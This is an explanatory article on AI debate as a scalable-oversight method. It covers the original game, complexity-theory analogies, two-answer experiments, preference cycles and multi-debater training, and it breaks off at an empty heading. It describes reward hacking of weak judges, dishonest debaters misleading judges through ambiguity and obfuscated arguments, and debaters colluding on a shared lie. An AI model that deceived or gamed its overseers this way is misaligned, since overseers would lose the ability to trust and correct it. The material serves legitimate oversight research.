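# AI debate as a method of oversight for open-ended questions

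## What AI debate is and why it has mostly been tested on two-answer questions

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue for their answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge decides which argued better. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one. Developers can use the verdict to train the debaters or to check an answer before relying on it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

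Debate is a method of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. Human raters say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and training pushes the model towards the preferred kind. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Or suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for a program to work out the staff's holiday pay. The totals look plausible, so the shopkeeper rates the program highly without noticing that it shortchanges part-timers. After many such ratings, the model produces work that looks right whether or not it is. *Debate Training Reduces Reward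 Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem when an AI model does the rating. The trained model learns to exploit its judge's systematic errors, which researchers call reward hacking, and the problem gets worse when the judge is the weaker of the two.

According to AISI, scalable oversight methods share the idea of reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. In a debate, a second system as capable as the first looks for mistakes in the first system's answer. A shopkeeper checking a payroll program, for example, no longer has to audit the program, only to follow an argument about whether one part-timer's pay is right. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

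AI debate is still a research topic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists better debate protocols as an open problem, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version of the game in five steps:

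1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

For step 4, the paper suggests instructing the judge to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The model would train by self-play, playing copies of itself over and over, as the program AlphaZero did to master Go. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the opening answer, since training has already penalised openings that an opponent could refute.

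The method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and the hope is that they reach a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own) in which each tells the truth as convincingly as it can. The rules favour the honest side in one respect, because a debater who lies must defend every part of the story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw to win. But Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe, and that some sound arguments rest on concepts the judge cannot grasp. In later trials with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that some dishonest strategies worked, including arguments with flaws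 too well hidden to find.

To work out how far such a game could extend a judge's reach, the paper uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a statement and returns true (1) or false (0). H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual stand-in for "feasible". Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one powerful model gives H a solution to check, H can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. When Alice debates an opponent, Bob, on a question q, she wins if she can make a statement x such that H returns true whatever reply y Bob gives, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for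 every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets H answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a claim it could not check alone. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge cannot count them all, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. These counts must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that one number, and Alice would have done better to give the true count at the start.

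Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only". The theorem assumes perfect play, which no trained model achieves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions, since H returns a single bit, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no. The mathematics of debate was therefore limited to two answers from the start, although the game itself allowed more.

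### Multi-agent debate is a different method

A separate line of research uses "debate" to mean a different method. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a language model each propose an answer, read one another's reasoning and revise until they reach a common answer. There is no weaker judge and no winner. The exchange is cooperative. Under the prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), for example, each model receives the others' solutions and must use them as "additional advice" in updating its own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two methods by the judge, whose task is to decide which answer or claim is correct.

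The distinction matters because multi-agent debate has had poor results. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of its gains to majority voting among the models' answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that discussion always lowered accuracy on one test of common sense. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that corrected their own work in isolation did at least as well on a set of hard exam questions as models that conferred. These experiments tested whether a group of models improves its own answer by talking, not whether an argument between two strong models helps a weaker judge, so they are not evidence for or against debate as oversight.

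### How the game shrank to two answers

In the 2018 game, an answer could be any sentence of moderate length, and Irving and colleagues sketched an extension to answers too long for the judge to read. The debaters did not have to take opposite sides. Irving and colleagues presented this as a safety feature, reasoning that if both debaters can argue for the same answer, training does not reward either one specifically for fooling the judge.

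The focus on two-answer questions began with the experiments in "AI safety via debate". In the first, the debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. There were ten possible digits, but one debater was made to be honest and the other to lie, so the judge had to choose between one true label and one false one. This was a good test because if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and self-play should find it. The paper also planned a game in which human debaters would argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. It recommended assigning sides at random, because if people chose their own sides, both might tell the truth and the game would test nothing.

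Later experimenters kept this form and moved it to text. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk on work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, described a judge who had to answer "a two-choice question" with help from two debaters, each assigned to argue for one side. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test on long stories that only the debaters could read. Most QuALITY questions have four options, and Bowman's team removed two of them. The debaters' rewards depended on the judge's reported confidence. If the judge was 75% confident in answer A, A's debater gained a little and B's lost a little. Judges also learned afterwards whether they were right, so that they would improve with practice.

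Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did the same on a larger scale at Google DeepMind. They used nine sets of questions, on subjects from college-level science to logic puzzles. Where a set was multiple-choice, they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. They scored the judge against the labels that came with the data. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote their own questions about little-known technologies, but each question still consists of one true and one false statement, with a debater for each. A survey of safety methods, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), describes debate as training systems to argue opposing sides of a "(binary) question", which implies that having two answers is part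 of the definition.

AI debate has mostly been tested on two-answer questions mainly because the results are easier to measure. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so every score can be compared with 50%. Carro and colleagues, for example, report that human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate, which is worse than chance, to 57.6% after it, which is somewhat better. An answer key (the known correct answers) lets experimenters mark each verdict right or wrong without assessing the quality of the arguments. Because they know which answer is false, they can also assign a debater to defend it and measure how often the judge accepts it.

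The last of these also allows the usual comparison for debate, called consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in roughly the judge's position. In most experiments, though, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, much more often than a capable model would choose it. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They therefore also examined "open" versions, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argues for the answer it would have picked itself. They left to future work a debate in which both sides choose freely and may agree, which the 2018 rules had allowed.

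The two-answer format also makes judging easier in a way that is not visible in the scores. One of the two answers is always right, so a judge who finds a fatal flaw in one knows the other is correct without having to understand it. Outside an experiment, there is no guarantee that either answer is correct.

Some recent work no longer gives debaters a fixed pair of answers. In the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, one model writes its own answer and another looks for faults in it but is free to agree. Kenton and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their 2026 training study. Both teams still used problems that a computer can mark, in programming, logic puzzles or mathematics, because they needed to know when the judge was wrong. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who had correct labels would train on them directly. They expect debate to be most needed where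 labels are missing, as in summaries of long documents, open-ended research and "subjective value judgments".

### Three kinds of open-ended question

An open-ended question is one without two fixed answers. Bowman expected that moving to such questions would mean giving models more freedom to choose which version of a claim they defend. How much else has to change depends on the kind of question, and three kinds need to be treated separately.

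A many-answer question has many possible short answers, some better than others. Irving and colleagues mention "What is the best article about cats?", with the whole internet as the material, and their main illustration of the game is another such question, where to go on vacation. These questions have no 50% baseline, and the judge can't find the best answer by elimination. A judge who learns that Bob's article is poor knows only that Alice's may be better, and a third article that neither debater mentioned may be better than both. Experimenters also can't simply assign one debater the wrong answer, since most answers are worse than the best one but not wrong, and an answer key would have to rank every candidate.

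The answer to a long-answer question is a report, plan, program or proof with many parts that can be wrong. The 2018 paper's example is a request for a hundred-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the policy by which central banks buy bonds to stimulate an economy. Such a summary may reach a sound conclusion and still misreport a study on page 40, so it can't be labelled simply correct or incorrect. It is also too long for the judge to take in. Irving and colleagues proposed that the debaters reveal small parts of the document as they argue, but the outcome then depends on which parts they pick.

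A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because of their values or prior beliefs. For example, two people can accept the same facts about countries that allow assisted dying and still disagree about whether the law should permit it. Many questions belong to more than one kind. Economists would both find errors in the summary of quantitative easing and dispute it. A contested question has no answer key. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objected that the early experiments used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, as in mathematics, while many real questions are "very gray". AISI's agenda, by contrast, assumes that every output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if no rater can see it at the time.

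Irving and colleagues, who invented AI debate, also had doubts about this. They wrote that a person could easily believe in debate for questions about cats and dogs and stay sceptical about complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument would move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". Calling a sentiment wrong presupposes a standard. In a two-answer experiment, the answer key is that standard, and it shows whether a judge who switches sides has corrected a mistake or made one. Assisted dying has no answer key, so an accuracy score cannot show whether a judge who switches has understood something new or given way to the better speaker.

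## Choosing among many possible answers

The question "Where should I go on vacation?" has thousands of possible answers, more than a judge could compare. Irving and colleagues used it to illustrate how a debate can still find the best answer. Alice opens with Alaska. From that answer alone, the judge can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob then names Bali, and the judge only has to decide which of the two is better.

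Alice has to name the best destination, because otherwise Bob can name a better one and win. In symbols, she needs an answer x such that x ≽ y for every answer y, where ≽ means that the judge likes x at least as much as y. The judge makes only one comparison, whether there are ten destinations or ten thousand, because Bob has already searched the alternatives for the one most likely to beat Alice's. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to easier ones. In amplification, the number of levels of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, just as a knockout tournament among 64 places takes six rounds.

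Once the debaters have given their opening answers, this is an ordinary two-answer debate, and the judge may still need help comparing the two. Bali sounds warmer than Alaska, so Bob is ahead at first. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has no reply that could change the judge's mind and resigns. It should not end when the judge feels sure, because this judge would have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing that it could be expedited.

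The argument works only if the judge ranks the destinations consistently, so that there is a best one to find, and if Bob can find a better answer when Alice's is poor. In self-play, Bob is a copy of Alice, so if the model never thinks of the Azores, neither debater will mention them and Alaska may win by default.

The debaters must also commit to their opening answers. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice responding to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Under their rules she loses, even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. If she could switch, a poor opening would not hurt her chances of winning, and training would no longer push her to open with the best answer she knows.

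### What commitment changed in the digit experiment

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gives early evidence on commitment. Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. They used a search program, rather than trained debaters, to choose the pixels that the honest debater and the liar each revealed. The program had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move to approximate perfect play.

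The game had two versions. In one, the judge chose among all ten labels, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. In the other, the liar committed to a false label at the start, and the judge compared only that label with the true one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without commitment | Honest wins with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
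| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

A liar who hasn't committed to an answer can hint at an 8 and then switch to a 3 when the honest debater reveals a pixel that doesn't fit an 8. If the liar has to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater can use every pixel to refute that one claim. Irving and colleagues thought this was why short debates can be powerful, since a claim declared in advance leaves fewer arguments to cover. Commitment also reduced the advantage of speaking second. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when the liar went first and 67.4% when the honest debater went first. With commitment, it won 90.4% and 87.4%.

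Commitment improves the results partly by making the task easier, since the judge chooses between two labels instead of ten. The researchers partly offset this by letting the liar try all nine false labels on each picture and win if any of them worked. The rise from 59.4% to 74.4% is a fairer test of debate itself, because the judge chose among ten labels both times. The false labels that still succeeded were mostly 8s and 9s, such as an 8 for a picture of a 5. The debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest one could not reveal the black gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

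The experiment provides little evidence about the other two conditions. The honest debater was given the right label instead of having to find it. The judge was a neural network that gives every label a numerical score, so its preferences form a ranking for any set of pixels, while a person's preferences among vacations may not.

### When no answer is best

Suppose a judge in London is choosing between Alaska, Bali and Crete, and cares about cost, weather and travel time. Alaska is the cheapest because a cousin there has a spare room.

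| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Alaska | Bali | Crete |
| Weather | Bali | Crete | Alaska |
| Travel time | Crete | Alaska | Bali |

Suppose Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation, and the judge compares destinations on cost, weather and travel time, preferring whichever is better on two of the three. Alaska beats Bali on cost and travel time, Bali beats Crete on cost and weather, and Crete beats Alaska on weather and travel time, so the judge's preferences form a cycle. If Alice opens with Alaska, Bob says Crete. If she opens with Crete, he says Bali, and if she opens with Bali, he says Alaska. The second speaker can always win, so the verdict depends on the order of speaking. Training would penalize Alice for every opening, and she would learn nothing about which destinations are better.

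Each of the judge's comparisons is sensible on its own, and the same kind of cycle appears in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on a benchmark of exam questions, counting one model as better than another if it did better on at least two of three measures, such as accuracy, speed and length of output. Cycles were widespread when the measures included both accuracy and efficiency. The search tried every combination of three measures and counted an exam subject as cyclic if it found even one cycle, so the result shows that such cycles are easy to find but doesn't show how often a particular judge would encounter one.

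Cycles can also arise when a judge uses a different criterion for each pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built cycles this way from AI responses to the same prompt, with each response beating the next on a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Debate may encourage this, because the debaters choose which qualities to discuss. Bob can talk about weather when defending Crete and about cost when defending Bali. The paper also includes sets with a fourth response that beats the other three on all the chosen qualities. In a debate, that response would be a safe opening despite the cycle among the others, so the judge needs only one answer that beats every other, not a complete ranking.

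AI judges' preferences can also form cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare the answers of three chatbots, two at a time. They counted violations of transitivity, the rule that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. GPT-4-Turbo violated it on 4% to 8% of the instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three chatbots were about equally good. That is a bad sign for debate, where two strong debaters will usually propose answers of similar quality. Both judges are now old, and better ones may be more consistent.

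### Panels of judges

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might counter belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, better than a single judge. But a majority can have cyclic preferences even if every judge is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the three criteria in the vacation table were three judges, the first would rank Alaska above Bali above Crete, the second Bali above Crete above Alaska, and the third Crete above Alaska above Bali. Two of the three would then prefer Alaska to Bali, two would prefer Bali to Crete, and two would prefer Crete to Alaska.

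How often pairwise votes form a cycle depends on how many options there are and how much the judges agree. When three judges rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or 5.6%. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that the chance of any answer winning all its pairwise votes falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three judges it falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers makes an overall winner about ten times less likely. The result still holds if some rankings are more common than others, within limits, but it assumes that the judges' rankings are independent random draws.

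Real voters agree more than that. According to *BallotRank* (2026), one candidate would have beaten every other head to head in 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections and in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. The same was true of only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting site, and the rest had a cycle or a tie. A handful of judges choosing among many suggestions probably resembles an online poll more than a council election.

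Replacing the panel with one AI model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and potential victims of a runaway car. Asked whom the car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain such patterns, and neither could the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. A statistical model that mixed several consistent rankings, like those of different voters, often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did, though Chawla and colleagues do not claim that the models work this way internally. The number of rankings needed also varied, with Gemma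 4 31B requiring only one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

### Repairs and their costs

Bob has an advantage in the cycle because he hears Alice's answer before choosing his own. An obvious fix is to make them answer at the same time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) covers this version. If both debaters then argue as well as possible, each pair of answers has a predictable result, so choosing an answer becomes a symmetric zero-sum game that can be written as a table of payoffs. For the three destinations, the game is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors, and at equilibrium each debater picks Alaska, Bali or Crete with equal probability. This removes Bob's advantage, but a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers.

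Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour in another training method, in which two models compete to write the response that people prefer. They proved that the models settle on a single response only if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Otherwise, if there are no ties, the models mix at least three responses. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it preserves responses that only a minority likes. A mixture is less useful to someone who has to book a flight, but it does work as a shortlist, because a fourth destination that lost to all three would never appear in it. Irving and colleagues also warned that simultaneous moves may make the game noisier or harder to learn. They suggested instead running two debates with the speaking order reversed, which doubles the amount the judge has to read. In a cycle, each debater would win the debate in which it spoke second.

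Graded scores were originally meant to solve a different problem. A debater who is losing a win-or-lose debate may as well gamble on a misleading argument, since a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one. Irving and colleagues suggested letting the judge give Alice any score between −1 and 1, and Bob the opposite, so that debaters would have no reason to take a gamble that lowers their average score. But scoring pairs of answers does not remove cycles. For example, Alaska might beat Bali by 0.2, Bali beat Crete by 0.2, and Crete beat Alaska by 0.2.

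Scoring each answer separately removes cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), since numbers can't form a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) makes this point about AI judges. It also reports that judges comparing pairs broke transitivity more often when they reasoned step by step, even though the reasoning made them more accurate.

For numerical questions, Kovařík and Carey score each debater by how much closer their answer is to the judge's final belief than their opponent's is. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 60%, Bob says 90%, and after the debate the judge believes 70%. Alice is off by 0.1 and Bob by 0.2, so Alice scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and Bob −0.1. In their model, if the judge updates perfectly on the evidence and each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, either debater can lead the judge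 to the true number alone, so the best strategy for both is to give that number.

Vacations have no such scale. If each destination gets three points for coming first on a criterion, two for second and one for third, all three finish with six. To break the tie, the judge must say how much sunshine a cheaper trip is worth, which is the kind of judgement that comparing pairs was supposed to avoid. Irving and colleagues admitted that they did not know how to ask people for such scores. Liu and colleagues proved that a single score per answer can represent the majority preferences of a group of judges only if those preferences contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, scoring the answers would impose a ranking that the group doesn't hold.

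Xu and colleagues calculated scores from a round-robin tournament, in which every competitor meets every other. This raised the correlation between the AI judge's ranking of chatbots and a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. But a round-robin among 100 destinations takes 4,950 comparisons, whereas the two-round debate takes one. To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues also devised a schedule that matches each newcomer mainly against competitors of similar strength.

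Letting the debaters agree helps when there is a best answer, because Bob can accept it instead of defending a worse one. When the answers form a cycle, so that each one loses to another, allowing agreement changes nothing by itself, since Bob can always win by disagreeing. Developers would have to reward agreement, and Irving and colleagues warned against that. If both debaters can win together, they may settle on the same lie, and neither has a reason to expose it.

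Pure competition between debaters gives the judge little protection if nothing they say can be checked. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that, in a model of two debaters with opposed interests, the judge does no better by listening to them than by ignoring them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Each debater wants only to persuade, so the messages carry no information. The proof assumes that debaters can say anything without penalty. In Kovařík and Carey's model, by contrast, the judge can check one fact per debate, so a debater loses by telling a lie that the opponent can point out.

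### Rewarding "there is no best answer"

Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare, answering each advantage of Bali with an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that she can't answer in this way.

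When the comparisons form a cycle, so that each destination loses to another, the best solution is probably to let a debater argue that no destination is best. Alice could open with that claim and support it with the three comparisons between Alaska, Bali and Crete. The judge can check each comparison, and Bob has to overturn at least one to win. The user still has to choose, but knows why the debate did not pick a destination and what the choice depends on.

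The same rule can cover questions that would take too long to debate. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the outcome of a game, with room for only 100 moves. Alice says this is too few to settle the outcome. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. Alice is right unless Bob wins within 100 moves.

It is hard to decide how much proof the judge should demand that a question can't be answered. If the judge accepts too little, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and debate becomes useless. Developers would notice that failure, but they might not notice the opposite one, where Alice confidently answers a question she should have called unanswerable and Bob can't show that she should have. Kovařík and Carey also mention the option of letting the judge disregard a debate that seems suspicious or uninformative.

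### More than two debaters

A question with many answers can be given many debaters, each defending one, but cycles cause trouble here too, because whoever schedules a knockout between the debaters can determine the winner. Suppose Alaska beats Bali, Bali beats Crete, and Crete beats Alaska. If the knockout starts with Alaska against Bali, Alaska wins and then loses to Crete. Starting with Bali against Crete makes Alaska the overall winner, and starting with Crete against Alaska makes Bali the winner.

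Training also becomes harder in theory. Irving and colleagues point out that a computer can find the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time (the class P) if the game is tabular, meaning small enough to write out every payoff. With three or more players, the problem belongs to the larger class PPAD. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general way to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* concludes that in some games, players would take prohibitively long to reach equilibrium.

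A third player makes such a difference because the zero-sum condition then hardly restricts the game. As *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) explains, any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a dummy player who makes no choices and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero. So a general method for three-player zero-sum games would also solve every two-player game, including those in which the players' interests partly coincide.

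In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, so it hardly matters to the players which one they reach. With more players, the equilibria can have different payoffs, and some may be much better for finding the truth. The same problem can arise with two debaters whose interests are not wholly opposed. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), which models debaters with mixed motives, avoids this problem by assuming that a planner steers them to the equilibrium most favourable to the truth, an assumption it calls "an obvious idealization".

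Grouping the debaters into two opposing teams doesn't make an equilibrium easy to find. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding one is as hard for two teams of two as for games in general. Their result applies to teammates who share a goal but choose independently, whereas one model that planned all its team's moves would count as a single player. Equilibria are still easy to find in some games with many players. If the players meet only in pairs and each pairing is zero-sum, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, as *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) notes. A debate in which each debater names one answer and the judge compares every pair would qualify.

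These results concern the hardest cases and exact or nearly exact solutions. Real debates, even between two models, are far too large to write out as tables, so the results don't prove that training many debaters would fail. Irving and colleagues concluded more modestly that methods for training several players existed in 2018, but the most impressive results had come from two-player games.

Irving and colleagues still saw an advantage in using more agents. In an ordinary debate, if Alice makes a false statement at step two, she has a reason to defend it at step seven. If a new pair of agents speaks at each step, and the judge decides which of the two made the better statement, the Alice at step seven gains nothing by defending what an earlier Alice said. But the judge must then assess individual statements from the middle of an argument. They compare this to Go, where an amateur can easily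 see who won but can't tell which moves were mistakes, even after the game. They thought this version might be stronger than a debate between two agents if researchers could solve the problems of training and judging. It can reproduce any two-debater format by giving all the Alices the same score, and they knew of no natural way to do the reverse.

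## Breaking a long answer into claims a judge can check

A hundred-page report on quantitative easing is too long for a judge to check, but a debate about it can end in a question that takes a minute to answer. Suppose Bob objects that the report overstates how far interest rates fell. Alice points to the five studies behind the figure. Bob disputes one of the studies, and Alice defends it by citing a table. They now disagree only about whether a number in that table is 0.5 or 0.05, so the judge looks it up, and whoever is wrong about the number loses the whole debate.

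### Debates between people

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people standing in for AI debaters. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

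At first the debaters wrote short statements in any form they liked, and the dishonest one could often avoid committing to anything. When an opponent asked whether the answer would be the same if the ice varied in density, one dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked an unrelated question. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. Even smart, motivated judges did not reliably get the answer right, though they spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters.

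The team therefore made the debaters argue about one objection at a time, which they called recursion. In each round, both debaters wrote a few claims supporting their position and then listed objections to the other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The rounds continued until nobody challenged an objection or the debate reached a limit on rounds. The judge decided only the last round, and its winner won the debate.

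Recursion gave the dishonest debater a new way to mislead, because a short claim out of context can often mean several things. In one debate, about an iceberg with a large air bubble floating in a tub, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't necessarily make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning made the challenged step true.

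Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent plans to attack, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids the attack. If it answers "only the ice", the opponent attacks the overflow, and if it answers "the ice and the air", the opponent attacks the increase. If copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The judge reads only the exchanges a debater quotes. Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes for human debaters, such as questioning a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate.

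In the complexity-theory analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium. A debater does best if its own copies can predict its answers and its opponent can't, which seems hard to achieve when the opponent is a copy of the same model.

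A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true. To address this, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) added a question to every round about which answer is better, given the claims made. The honest debater could then make that question the subject of the next round. Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring for claims about probability, which are common in plans. If the honest debater correctly gives an event a 98% chance and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%, a judge who rewards the better guess will favour the dishonest debater whenever the event happens, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence heavily enough for the true probability to earn the best average score.

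The questions in these long debates were not open-ended. The team preferred puzzles with one answer that was clearly right to anyone who understood the problem. Several promising puzzles failed this test because the team realised, while preparing the dishonest side's case, that the wording was too vague and another answer was reasonable. Later they added a "question-definer", a person who told the debaters what the puzzle's wording meant without seeing the debate. Someone who asks whether quantitative easing worked may not have decided what "worked" means, and a good report has to help with that. The team deliberately kept this work out of the experiments so that the debates would not turn into arguments about definitions.

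### Flaws that neither debater can find

Recursion works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that neither would, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she could not find the mistake.

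Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but it is so large that neither can find the error. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

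Barnes and Christiano also describe a method that works in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F", and otherwise it is "A". The debater can then split each claim in the same way. After ten splits there are 1,024 claims with a single error among them, and an opponent who guesses at every split finds it about once in a thousand debates.

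The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, they reached about 30 claims before finishing half of one argument. The judge also often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge. Having the debaters write everything out doesn't solve this either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach its answer in a few steps while the version a person could check is too long even for the model to write.

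Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would reveal a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its parts are wrong. They believed many important decisions lack such an argument. For example, long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even when the expert cannot set out steps that a layperson could verify.

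### Checking a robust argument at random

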